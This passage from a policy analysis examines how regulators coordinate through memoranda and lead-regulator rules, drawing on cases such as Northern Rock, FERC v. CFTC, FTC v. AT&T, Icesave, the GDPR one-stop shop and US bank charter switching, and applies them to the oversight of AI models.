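Memoranda occasionally carry some weight in court. Freeman and Rossi found hints, including a 2006 case about water for a protected habitat, that a memorandum can create obligations for an agency, but they consider such rulings fairly rare. A memorandum can also record how two agencies understand the law. A judge may consider their shared view but still has to decide what the statute means.

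### The case for agreements, and its limits

Freeman and Rossi's main example is the approval of power lines across federal land, which requires permits from several agencies. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the process. The department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum in 2006 that made the department the lead agency. Little changed, and companies kept applying to one agency after another.

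In 2009 nine agencies signed a new agreement. The Interior and Agriculture departments, the major managers of federal land, would lead on projects there, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would lead on the rest. The agencies also agreed to review applications together, on clear timelines and with a single set of records. Freeman and Rossi argue that this kind of agreement saves applicants and agencies money, and improves decisions because the agencies pool what they know. Freeman was a White House adviser on energy and climate in 2009 and 2010, which may partly explain this optimism.

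But Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that agencies sign memoranda and then neglect them, sometimes for years. A new administration may lose interest, and a disgruntled agency can block an agreement by refusing to cooperate. They conclude that success may require a central coordinator, especially where agencies are reluctant. The 2006 memorandum had both a coordinator and an instruction from Congress, yet it seems not to have changed how the other eight agencies worked.

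Legislatures can impose stronger duties than a memorandum can. When FERC licenses a hydroelectric dam, it must ask other federal agencies for recommendations. It may reject a recommendation only if following it would conflict with FERC's legal duties, and it must publish its reasons. In some fields, an agency can't issue a rule until another agency agrees. Agencies can also write rules jointly, which binds them more firmly than a memorandum does, but joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010.

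### Northern Rock

When the bank Northern Rock ran into trouble in 2007, three British authorities shared responsibility for financial stability under a memorandum of understanding. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the overall structure of regulation. The Treasury had no operational role in the other two bodies, but if a major bank got into severe difficulty, it had to authorise any rescue and any use of public money (National Audit Office, 2009).

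Northern Rock relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets and was in difficulty from August 2007. On 14 September it announced that the Treasury had authorised an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days. It was Britain's first run on a bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, put the main blame on Northern Rock's directors for a reckless business model. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to stop the bank from endangering the financial system. A better memorandum would not have fixed either problem.

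The committee's criticism of how the three authorities worked together is more relevant here. They had not prepared adequately for the loan, which the committee thought they should have completed and announced within hours of the decision, not days. Senior officials had also not planned how to announce the government guarantee of deposits that proved necessary to stop the run. The committee concluded that the arrangements lacked a clear leadership structure and a strategy for communicating with the public.

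Responsibility for the loan itself was fairly clear on paper, since the Treasury had to authorise it and the Bank had to lend the money. But nobody had the job of making the whole operation work, from the first warning to the announcement and the guarantee. Regulators dealing with a faulty AI model could easily repeat this mistake, with each knowing exactly which firm it oversees but none responsible for getting the model repaired.

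The authorities also lacked the power to intervene early enough in a failing bank, as Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told MPs. The Treasury Committee proposed a special legal regime that would let an authority step in while customers kept access to their insured deposits. It wanted a single authority to hold the new powers, but not the FSA, because it thought some tension between regulators was healthy. Instead it proposed a new deputy governor at the Bank responsible for financial stability.

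There were signs of these weaknesses before the run. In February 2007, seven months earlier, the Treasury Committee questioned all three authorities about how the memorandum was working. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, later said that the Treasury's lack of preparation had been evident as early as 2004 and that little had been done about it, according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*. A memorandum can assign roles in a crisis, but the authorities still have to rehearse them.

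The Treasury Committee did not want to dismantle the three-way arrangement. The government at first proposed to reform it, but the committee called the reforms largely cosmetic. *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*, in the trade magazine MPA, reports the MPs' complaint that many bodies now had formal responsibility for financial stability, whereas previously nobody did. The MPs still could not tell who would have executive authority in a crisis.

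### Two regulators and one gas trader

In the United States, FERC oversees physical energy markets and the CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The two markets influence each other, so a trader who manipulates gas futures may also change what people pay for gas.

Brian Hunter traded natural gas for the hedge fund Amaranth. In 2006 he sold large volumes of gas futures while holding other positions that would gain if the price fell, according to The Regulatory Review's *Which Federal Agency Can Police Futures Markets?*. The CFTC sued Hunter in 2007. The law firm King & Spalding notes that FERC filed its own enforcement action the next day and eventually fined him $30 million.

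Hunter appealed, arguing that FERC had no jurisdiction over futures, and the CFTC joined the case on Hunter's side. FERC replied that the Energy Policy Act of 2005 had widened its authority over manipulation, and that the futures trades had affected prices in the gas markets it regulated. On 15 March 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against FERC, as Akin Gump's *Federal Court Rules FERC has no Authority to Police Natural Gas* (2013) reports. The CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction over futures, and nothing in the 2005 Act clearly took that away. The Act required the agencies to coordinate, but according to the summary in Midpage's *Hunter v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the court held that this duty left the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction intact.

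Throughout the dispute, the two agencies had a memorandum, signed in October 2005, that gave them a way to exchange trading data. But it did not explicitly recognise that their jurisdictions might overlap, as JD Supra's *CFTC and FERC Issue Long-Awaited Memoranda* points out.

The dispute caused a long delay, although the CFTC had the legal authority to act against Hunter throughout. Its case was on hold while the agencies argued about jurisdiction. According to Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Rejects FERC's Arguments in Brian Hunter Appeal* (2013), the case was still pending when the appeals court ruled, about six years after the CFTC filed it. By then FERC's fine had also proved invalid.

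Congress had already tried to prevent such disputes through the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 reform of financial regulation, which required FERC and the CFTC to agree memoranda by January 2011. The requirement was partly a response to earlier quarrels over investigations, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC and CFTC Enter into Long-Awaited MOUs* (2014). The agencies signed the memoranda on 2 January 2014, three years late.

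FERC and the CFTC signed two documents on the same day. The four-page memorandum on jurisdiction sets out how they notify each other of possible overlaps and coordinate their response. It did not settle their main disagreement. Akin Gump's *FERC-CFTC Memoranda of Understanding Finalized Three Years Late* says the agencies still disagreed about whether FERC could police financial markets when manipulation there affected physical energy prices.

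The memorandum on information went better. The agencies soon made a first transfer of market data and set up a joint staff group on surveillance, according to Zwirb's *CFTC and FERC Implement Information-Sharing MOU*. Later in 2014, Sean Collins, a senior surveillance official at FERC, said the agreement had greatly helped FERC fight manipulation, as Energy Risk reported in *CFTC accord bolsters Ferc drive to catch manipulation*. One official's praise is weak evidence, although Collins was well placed to know whether the data were useful.

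The same agencies signed both documents on the same day, under the same order from Congress, so none of these factors explains why the documents differ. Sharing data means some extra work for an agency, but giving up a claim to jurisdiction leaves it with fewer cases and less standing. Regulators that share jurisdiction over an AI model would probably find it much easier to agree on exchanging complaints and test results than on who may investigate the developer.

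### The phone company exemption

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but the FTC Act exempts common carriers, which are businesses such as railways and telephone companies that carry goods or messages for the general public. Congress created the exemption in 1914 to avoid conflict with the agency that already regulated carriers. Congress never defined "common carrier", and a century later AT&T Mobility used the exemption to challenge the FTC's authority over mobile internet.

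AT&T had sold plans with unlimited mobile data. From 2011 it sharply slowed the connections of unlimited customers who used more than a certain amount of data, whether or not the network was busy. In 2014 the FTC sued, alleging that the company had misled customers about what "unlimited" meant. AT&T replied that, as a telephone company, it was exempt from the FTC's authority in every part of its business. The FTC argued that the exemption covered only common-carrier services, which did not include mobile data at the time of the suit.

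In August 2016, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with AT&T that the common-carrier exemption depends on a firm's status, so a common carrier is exempt in everything it does. In February 2018, a larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, holding that the exemption depends on activity and covers only a firm's common-carrier services.

AT&T's case for the status reading had some force. The words "common carriers" describe a kind of firm, and the same sentence of the Act exempts meatpackers only "insofar as" their own statute covers them, which suggests that Congress could write a narrower exemption when it wanted one. But Congress added that phrase in 1958, and the larger panel thought it was little evidence of what legislators had meant in 1914. Some carriers of that period also ran amusement parks, and courts treated a company as a common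 carrier for some purposes and not for others.

Which regulator can act depends on this reading and on whether the law treats internet access as common carriage. The table shows the result of each of the four combinations for a telephone company that also sells broadband.

| | Broadband is not common carriage | Broadband is common carriage |
|---|---|---|
| **Exemption by status** | The FTC cannot act because the firm is a carrier; the FCC cannot apply its common-carrier rules because the service is not carriage | The FCC covers broadband; the FTC cannot reach the firm's other businesses, such as home security |
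| **Exemption by activity** | The FTC covers unfair or deceptive practices in broadband | The FCC covers broadband; the FTC covers the other businesses |

The top left cell shows the gap that the 2016 ruling threatened to open. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC* reports that both agencies recognised this gap. Under the status reading, the FTC would also have had jurisdiction over a company that sold only broadband but not over one that sold the same broadband alongside a telephone service.

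The FCC could not simply have taken over the case. As the Ninth Circuit noted, it cannot seek refunds for customers and can penalise only the previous year's conduct, while AT&T's slowdowns went back to at least 2011. In their 2015 memorandum, the agencies had recorded their shared view that the exemption depended on activity. The court gave this view some deference but relied mainly on the statute's history and a long line of earlier cases.

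In December 2017, the larger panel was still considering the case and the FCC was about to stop treating broadband as common carriage. That month, the FCC and FTC agreed on a memorandum dividing oversight of internet providers. The FCC would act if a provider failed to publish required information about its service, and the FTC would act if that information was false or the provider otherwise treated customers deceptively or unfairly. The agencies also agreed to share complaints.

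Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees both agencies, called the agreement "effectively worthless" because the court had not yet decided whether the FTC had authority over broadband providers. The Benton Institute's *Ranking Member Pallone on Memorandum of Understanding Between FTC and FCC* (2017) reproduces the statement. Pallone opposed the whole change of policy, but his legal point was sound. If AT&T had won, the FTC could not have carried out its part of the agreement at many of the largest providers. The February 2018 ruling removed the problem without any change to the memorandum.

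The FCC first classified broadband as common carriage in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018, and restored the classification in April 2024, when it also signed the memorandum with the FTC that the first table describes. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit suspended the new order that August and struck it down on 2 January 2025. Its decision, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), held that broadband providers offer an "information service" and that the FCC therefore lacks authority to regulate them as common carriers.

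Under that ruling, the FCC generally has no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Together with the activity reading of 2018, the ruling leaves the FTC as the main federal consumer protection authority for broadband, as shown in the bottom left cell. The FTC does not fully replace the FCC, however. The FCC's 2024 order banned providers from blocking or slowing traffic and from selling faster delivery to favoured services, whereas the FTC would have to show that such conduct was unfair, deceptive or anticompetitive. That may be difficult if the provider discloses it to customers. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), from a privacy group that had supported the FCC, called the ruling a significant blow to consumer privacy.

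The 2024 memorandum was to take effect on the same date as the order, so it now has little to govern. It is unclear whether the 2017 memorandum has ended, because the clause terminating it is in the 2024 agreement. The 2015 memorandum, which the agencies did not tie to any order, has outlasted the disputes around it.

### Unclear responsibility, delay and missing powers

Unclear responsibility is the easiest problem for regulators to solve by agreement, provided they put someone in charge of the whole job as well as each part. For the faulty AI model, they would need to name someone to collect evidence from every sector, approach the developer and check that the repair had reached each product. The memorandum used in the Northern Rock rescue assigned tasks to three authorities but didn't put anyone in charge of coordinating the overall response.

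Delay is harder to prevent. FERC and the CFTC missed a statutory deadline by three years, and the 2006 power line agreement hardly changed how long companies waited. A deadline probably works better if something happens automatically when it passes. For example, regulators could agree that whichever of them received a complaint would handle it if they had not decided who should within 30 days. This would still depend on their goodwill, but they would not have to negotiate every case.

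Where a regulator lacks a power, the AT&T case suggests that legislators should pay attention to how they describe the firms they cover. AI developers, like telephone companies, do many different things. The FTC Act still exempts banks, whatever activity they are engaged in. If an American bank built an AI system and sold it to energy suppliers, the FTC could not use its main consumer protection power against the bank, although it could use that power against AT&T for selling the same system.

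Defining jurisdiction by activity avoids that result, but someone then has to classify the activity. American officials and judges spent a decade disagreeing about how to classify broadband, which is a fairly uniform service. An AI agent that explains a household budget, recommends a loan and then files the application could move in and out of a financial regulator's remit within a single conversation.

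## Who decides which regulator leads, and what if the leader is slow?

A lead regulator can provide what was missing at Northern Rock, a single body responsible for the whole job. But regulators need a rule for choosing the leader, preferably one that saves them from negotiating every case. The others also need a way to act if the leader is slow. The table compares four rules in use.

| Basis | Who leads | Who can override the leader |
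|---|---|---|
| Sector | The regulator of the industry concerned | In Britain, the CMA in competition cases; in Hong Kong telecoms, nobody |
| Order of decision | The sector regulator decides the technical questions, and the competition authority follows | The courts |
| Home country | The authority of the country that licensed the firm | The host country's authority, in an emergency |
| Main establishment | The authority of the country where the firm has its European headquarters | A board of all the national authorities |

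### By sector: telecoms in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Competition Commission enforces competition law across the economy. The Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, has the same powers over companies in those two industries. The legislature required them to sign a memorandum and listed the subjects it had to cover, including how they would divide cases and resolve disputes.

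Under the memorandum that the Competition Commission (2015) signed with the Communications Authority, whichever regulator learns of a case tells the other, and they agree on who will lead, usually the Communications Authority. The leader makes all the decisions, including whether to go to the Competition Tribunal. They can transfer the lead only if both agree that new facts or circumstances justify it.

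Two senior officials try to settle any disagreement, and if they fail it goes to the heads of the two organisations, with no higher authority to decide if they disagree too. The Competition Commission is the principal competition authority, but the memorandum does not let it take a case from a slow sector regulator, as the CMA can in Britain. It could presumably still open its own case, because the memorandum isn't binding and leaves both authorities' powers intact, but it would be disregarding an agreement it had signed.

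The rule is simple to apply when a case clearly belongs to telecoms. In 2019, for example, the Communications Authority reviewed the broadband company HKBN's purchase of its rival WTT and accepted commitments. This was an easy test, since Hong Kong's merger rule generally applies only to companies with a telecoms carrier licence.

An AI case would be harder. The shared powers cover firms that hold or need a telecoms or broadcasting licence, or are exempt from needing one. If two operators' pricing agents colluded, the Communications Authority would normally lead against the operators. But the developer of the model behind both agents would probably have no licence, which would put the case partly outside the shared powers. The two authorities have to agree case by case how to handle such cases.

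### By order of decision: the Bharti Airtel ruling

Reliance Jio, a new Indian mobile operator, launched its service in September 2016. Its customers' calls to other networks had to pass through points of interconnection, the links between networks. Jio complained that the established operators provided too few of these links and that more than 75% of calls were failing, according to The Week's *DCC approves TRAI's Rs 3,050 cr penalty on Airtel, Vodafone Idea* (2019). The operators blamed Jio for giving free service to millions of people during what it called a test phase.

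Jio complained to the telecoms regulator, TRAI. It also told the Competition Commission of India (CCI) that Airtel, Vodafone and Idea had formed a cartel against it. In October 2016, about three months after Jio first wrote to it, TRAI found that the three operators had broken their licence conditions, and recommended penalties. The following April, the CCI voted three to two to order its own investigation. The operators challenged the order, and the Bombay High Court quashed it.

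The Supreme Court upheld that result in December 2018 in *Competition Commission of India versus Bharti Airtel Limited and Others*. Justice Sikri held that TRAI should first decide the technical questions, such as whether Jio's demands were reasonable and whether the operators owed it any links during the test phase. Otherwise the two authorities might reach conflicting conclusions. But the court rejected the operators' argument that TRAI had exclusive jurisdiction. Once TRAI had made findings against them, the CCI could investigate whether they had acted together, which TRAI was not equipped to do.

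This sequence makes sense if the second question depends on the first, but the CCI argued that it did not. In its view, three operators that agreed to refuse links would be breaking competition law whatever their licences allowed, even though an operator that refused them on its own might be acting lawfully.

The court also set no deadline and left it unclear when TRAI's stage would end. TRAI had published its findings in 2016, but it could only recommend a penalty for the government's telecoms department to impose. The department returned the recommendation in April 2017, and TRAI repeated it in May. In 2019 the department's top decision-making body approved the penalty, then asked TRAI whether to revise it because of the industry's poor finances. The department imposed the full 30.5 billion rupees in October 2021, as The Tribune's *DoT slaps Rs 3,050-crore fine on Airtel, Voda Idea* reports.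 A competition authority that waited for the penalty would have waited five years, even though TRAI had been quick.

A recent case has narrowed the rule. Asianet Digital Network, a cable distributor in Kerala, complained to the CCI that the broadcaster JioStar gave a competing distributor extra discounts through separate marketing agreements. JioStar replied that TRAI had to decide first, and accused Asianet of forum shopping. The Kerala High Court (2025) rejected both arguments. It limited the Bharti Airtel ruling to its facts, because TRAI had already been handling Jio's complaint in that case, which was about licence conditions. TRAI had also written in 2017 that any rule it made on marketing fees was bound to be "porous". If Asianet had needed to start with TRAI, it would have been waiting for a regulator that had chosen not to regulate the matter.

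The Kerala court gave the CCI eight weeks to finish, according to *JioStar Takes CCI Battle to Supreme Court Over Kerala TV Market Probe* (Outlook Business). The Supreme Court dismissed JioStar's appeal in January 2026, as Patel reported in *Legal blow for JioStar as India's top court dismisses bid* (2026). Until then, firms under investigation had a good argument for delay, because the Bombay High Court had stopped a similar case against the broadcaster Star India in 2019.

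A developer whose model is used in several industries could make that argument several times. If each sector regulator first had to decide whether its own rules had been broken, an authority with power over the developer could not act until the slowest regulator had decided.

### By home country: Icesave

A bank licensed in one country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can open branches in all the others. The regulator in its home country supervises the whole bank, including the foreign branches, and the home country's deposit insurance covers their customers. In 2008 the host country's regulator shared responsibility for checking that a branch had enough cash to meet withdrawals and could take precautionary measures in an emergency, but it did not supervise the bank's overall solvency.

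The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used this system to offer online savings accounts called Icesave, in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. By October 2008 Icesave had more than 400,000 customers in the two countries, more than the population of Iceland. The Icelandic regulator was responsible for supervising a bank whose failure would mostly hurt savers abroad.

In 2008 Britain's Financial Services Authority pressed Landsbanki to move its British accounts into a subsidiary, a separate British company that the Authority itself would supervise. The bank had not moved them when Iceland's regulator took control of it on 7 October. The next day the British Treasury froze the bank's UK assets under a law passed mainly to deal with terrorism. The British and Dutch governments compensated savers and tried to recover the money from Iceland. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which applies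 the single market's rules to Iceland, held that Iceland had not broken deposit insurance rules by failing to pay after its banking system collapsed.

Landsbanki also owned Heritable, a British bank. On the day Landsbanki failed, the British authorities transferred Heritable's savings accounts to another bank, ING Direct. They could do this because Heritable was a British company under British supervision. With Icesave, the host country had some influence before the collapse but used its strongest power only afterwards.

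Home-country leadership therefore depends on the home regulator having enough staff and enough reason to protect people in other countries. With AI, it could lack either. A small country's regulator might lead oversight of a model that banks and energy suppliers use across the world, with few of the complaints coming from its own citizens.

### By main establishment: the GDPR one-stop shop

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018, each country has its own authority. In cross-border cases, an arrangement called the one-stop shop lets a company deal mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on them. The one-stop shop doesn't apply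 to a company with no European establishment, which is why several authorities could act separately on ChatGPT in 2023.

Unlike the home regulator of a bank, the lead authority has to show its draft decision to the others, and they can outvote it. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, sets out the procedure in the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

1. Someone complains to any of the authorities, or an authority starts a case itself. The authorities identify the leader and the others concerned, such as those in countries where the affected people live.
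2. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information.
3. It sends the others a draft decision.
4. They can raise reasoned objections. If there are none, the lead authority adopts its decision.
5. If it accepts the objections, it sends round a revised draft. If it rejects them, the dispute goes to the Board.
6. The Board makes a binding decision, and the lead authority adopts a final decision based on it.

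In urgent cases, any authority can also take measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the leader. If it wants permanent measures, it asks the Board for an urgent opinion or binding decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks of receiving a complete file. The Board can then instruct the relevant authority to adopt final measures.

A dispute over advertising on Meta's Facebook and Instagram went through both procedures. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb complained that the services made users accept personalised advertising. In the drafts it circulated in October 2021, the DPC accepted Meta's argument that the advertising was part of its contract with users. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the Board overruled the DPC on this point. The DPC then fined Meta €390 million in total, far more than it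 had proposed.

Meta changed its legal justification for most of the advertising, but Norway's authority thought the practice was still unlawful. The authority imposed a temporary ban in Norway in July 2023 and then asked the Board for an urgent decision. In October the Board instructed the DPC to impose final measures. By then the complaints were more than five years old. Meta's court challenge to the urgent decision was still pending at the end of 2025.

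### Is the Irish authority too slow?

In May 2021, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. Critics say Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is too slow and too lenient. The DPC has replied that its largest cases raise new legal questions, that companies have a right to a full hearing, and that a rushed decision would not survive an appeal.

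The DPC can also point to its fines. In 2025 it imposed about 46% of all GDPR fines by value, and it and the French authority together imposed nearly 90%, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. But the DPC issued only four fines, and one of them, against TikTok for sending users' data to China, made up €530 million of its €530.8 million total. The figure is good evidence that the DPC will punish a large company, but little evidence of how quickly the DPC works.

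The TikTok case took 43 months, from September 2021 to April 2025. Consultation with other countries does not seem to be the main cause of the delay, since two purely national cases took similar lengths of time. The DPC's inquiry into the Irish social protection department's use of facial matching took 47 months, and the French authority's case about a data breach at the software company Mobius took 37. Three cases can't establish an average, but they suggest that investigations of this kind are slow even when one authority has full control.

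Between 2020 and 2023 the Board settled nine disputes over draft decisions. Eight involved drafts from Ireland's DPC, partly because it leads on so many of the biggest companies. The Board issued no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, according to Mondaq. By this measure it overturned none of that year's drafts, although the one-stop shop had 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions.

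The EDPB takes this as a sign that the authorities are better at reaching agreement. That is plausible, since after nine rulings the DPC has a good idea of which drafts the others will reject. The other authorities may also have become more reluctant to object, because disputes with large companies now continue in court for years. The EDPB was a party to 15 court cases in 2025, most of them attempts to annul its binding decisions. WhatsApp challenged a decision from 2021, and the EU's highest court did not rule on whether the company could bring the case at all until February 2026.

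The DPC sued the Board over three of the 2022 decisions, which required it to investigate Meta's services further. It argued that the Board could not order a national authority to do this. The EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. The Board can therefore make a lead authority investigate more thoroughly, but doing so at the end of a long case prolongs it further.

### Deadlines from April 2027

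In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. According to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, it covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date, so it will not speed up existing cases. The table gives the main time limits in the text published by the Council of the EU.

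| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after it confirms that it is the leader |
| The others comment on the summary | 4 weeks, with 2 more if needed |
| The lead authority answers their comments | 4 weeks, with 2 more in complex cases |
| The lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after it confirms that it is the leader, with up to 12 more in exceptional cases |
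| The lead authority sends a draft decision in a simple case | 12 months, with up to 2 more if national law requires extra proceedings |

The early summary may be the most useful change. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the leader must ask the Board to decide before the investigation goes much further. Under this rule, the argument about what the DPC should have investigated at Meta would have come up within months of the complaints instead of four years later. The rule does not cover investigations that an authority starts itself.

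The 15-month limit is weaker than it looks, because the lead authority decides whether to extend it. The other authorities can object, and the leader must take account of their objections, but they can't block an extension. If the leader takes extra time and still produces no draft, an authority that has warned it of a need to act may adopt a provisional measure in its own country. That authority would normally have to show that the matter was urgent, but here the law will presume urgency.

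The presumption arises only after an extension, so if the leader lets the 15 months pass without one, the other regulators have to prove urgency in the usual way. If the leader takes the full extension, the other regulators could not rely on the presumption before July 2029, even in a case opened on the first day of the new rules. The provisional measure would still last no more than three months.

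A late decision will remain valid, so a company cannot escape a penalty just because its regulator was slow. If the regulator fails to deal with a complaint, the person who made it can go to court, and the judge will have to consider whether the regulator missed the time limits.

### Which overrides do regulators use?

The Board used its override nine times in four years, while the CMA took no cases from sector regulators in the ten years to 2024. One likely reason is that overriding is easier for the Board. A lead authority that rejects its colleagues' objections has to refer the dispute to the Board, so nobody has to decide to intervene. The lead authority also keeps the case and writes the final decision. The CMA would have to choose to step in, offend a regulator it works with every month, and find its own staff to finish the investigation.

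But the Board's dispute procedure can correct a decision that is too lenient only once the lead authority has issued a draft. If no draft arrives, the other authorities have only the urgency procedure. Before the Norwegian case, the Board had received just one request for an urgent binding decision, from Hamburg's authority in 2021, and had refused it. A single leader gives a company one authority to answer to and one set of findings, but if that leader is slow, people in every country wait. A developer might replace a faulty AI model several times before a 27-month limit expired.

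Data protection authorities can vote on one another's draft decisions because they all enforce the same law, whereas the regulators in the AI example mostly enforce different ones. A lead regulator could deal with the developer of the faulty model, much as a Lead Overseer deals with technology suppliers to EU financial firms, but it could not make the other regulators' decisions for them. This limits the damage a slow leader can do, because the energy regulator could act against its own supplier without waiting for anyone.

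## Do firms choose the regulator that suits them?

If a firm's licence or headquarters determines its lead regulator, the firm has a reason to choose either one with the regulator in mind. American banking offers unusually good evidence on whether firms do this, because a bank there can change its regulator by changing its charter, the licence that allows it to operate.

### Charters and fees

A commercial bank in the United States can hold a national or state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises national banks. A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal regulator, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The FDIC also insures deposits at all these banks. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS)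 supervised thrifts, savings institutions that mainly make home loans.

State and national charters once differed widely in what they allowed banks to do, but most of those differences have gone. Small banks tend to prefer state charters, which are cheaper and come with a regulator who is easier to reach. Large banks that operate in many states tend to prefer a single national regulator.

Fees give the regulators a stake in the choice. The OCC gets almost all its budget from the banks it supervises, and most state departments also charge fees (Rezende 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). When Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget (Rosen 2005, *Switching primary federal regulators*). When its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its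 revenue.

A regulator that fears such a loss can try to keep its banks by being cheap, quick or helpful. It can also be lenient, and in the 1970s Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "competition for laxity".

### One bank, two examiners

It is hard to tell which regulator is more lenient by comparing their ratings, because banks choose their regulators. A regulator that attracts weak banks might give many bad ratings and still be too lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation between state and federal examiners. Congress passed a law in 1994 to spare state banks two examinations in the same year, which let the examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks.

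Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The name stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and makes it harder to get approval for a merger.

Under the rotation, a fixed schedule determines who examines a bank. If a bank repeatedly gets worse ratings in its federal years, the likely cause is the examiner, because there is no reason for the bank's health to rise and fall on that schedule. Agarwal and colleagues compared ratings in this way at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. They included only banks with a previous rating of 1 or 2, since weaker banks leave the rotation.

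| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

On average, federal examiners rated the same bank about 0.095 points worse than state examiners did, roughly equivalent to one examination in ten coming out a full point worse. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. The measured gap may understate the real difference, because some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts in the months before federal examiners arrived.

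After a federal examination, banks also held slightly more capital and reported slightly lower profits and more nonperforming loans. The share of nonperforming loans rose by about 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. Lending did not grow more slowly, so there is no sign that the tougher federal examiners restricted credit.

It is less clear whether the softer ratings did harm. More banks failed in states where the gap between state and federal ratings was wide, and banks there repaid less of the bailout money they received in the financial crisis. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. But states did not get lenient regulators at random, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove causation. A local recession, for example, could make examiners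 more lenient and also cause banks to fail.

State examiners became gentler when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in unemployment widened the gap by about half. Agarwal and colleagues think state regulators were protecting local jobs and lending, and that some also lacked trained and experienced staff. Examiners in the more lenient states moved into the financial industry less often, and the researchers found no support for the suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

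The rotation itself seems to have made supervision more lenient. Banks that had faced both regulators every year received ratings about 0.08 points better, relative to similar national banks and thrifts, once the two began to alternate. Regulators that share oversight of an AI developer might also take turns to save money, but the more lenient one could then undo part of the stricter one's work.

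*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) also uses the rotation as a source of nearly random variation in how strictly examiners treated banks early in the financial crisis. Because the banks in the rotation did not pick their examiners, the results show that regulators can apply identical rules differently, but not that banks take advantage of this. The only hint Agarwal and colleagues report that banks do so is that new and relocating banks were more common in states with lenient regulators.

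### What happens when banks switch

Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in nine switched at least once. A third of the switches followed a merger, when two banks with different regulators often had to settle on one. Managers gave other ordinary reasons. Chase moved its Delaware bank in 1990 to sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand nationwide more easily.

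If regulators were attracting banks by tolerating more risk, banks that switched should have failed more often. Rosen excluded banks that had just merged and found that those switching after 1991 became more profitable. Their annual return on assets rose by about 0.2 percentage points within five years. They failed more often than other banks with similar accounts, but no more often than Rosen's model predicted from their condition when they switched. Rosen concluded that competition between regulators had been beneficial.

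That conclusion rests on data from a calm period. Rosen's failure data end in 2004, and the failure rate among banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 was 0.17%, which amounts to one or two banks.

Rezende's data run to 2012, so they include the financial crisis. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. This could mean that regulators accept only the better applicants, as they are supposed to. Rezende therefore used fees, which give banks a reason to switch that has nothing to do with their safety. Rezende worked out from the regulators' price lists what each would charge a bank of a given size, and used the differences to predict which banks would switch.

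By this method, switching cut a typical bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost nothing, from 12% for national banks and 14% for state banks. Simpler comparisons gave smaller effects, with the chance falling to about 5%. Rezende attributes most of the difference to the mathematical form of the models, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Bank failures also suggest that some banks that switched regulators had better ratings than they deserved. Among banks with a rating of 2 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about 50% more likely to fail by 2012 than those that had not. Among banks with a rating of 1, those that had switched were about three times as likely to fail. Switching itself may not have caused any of these failures.

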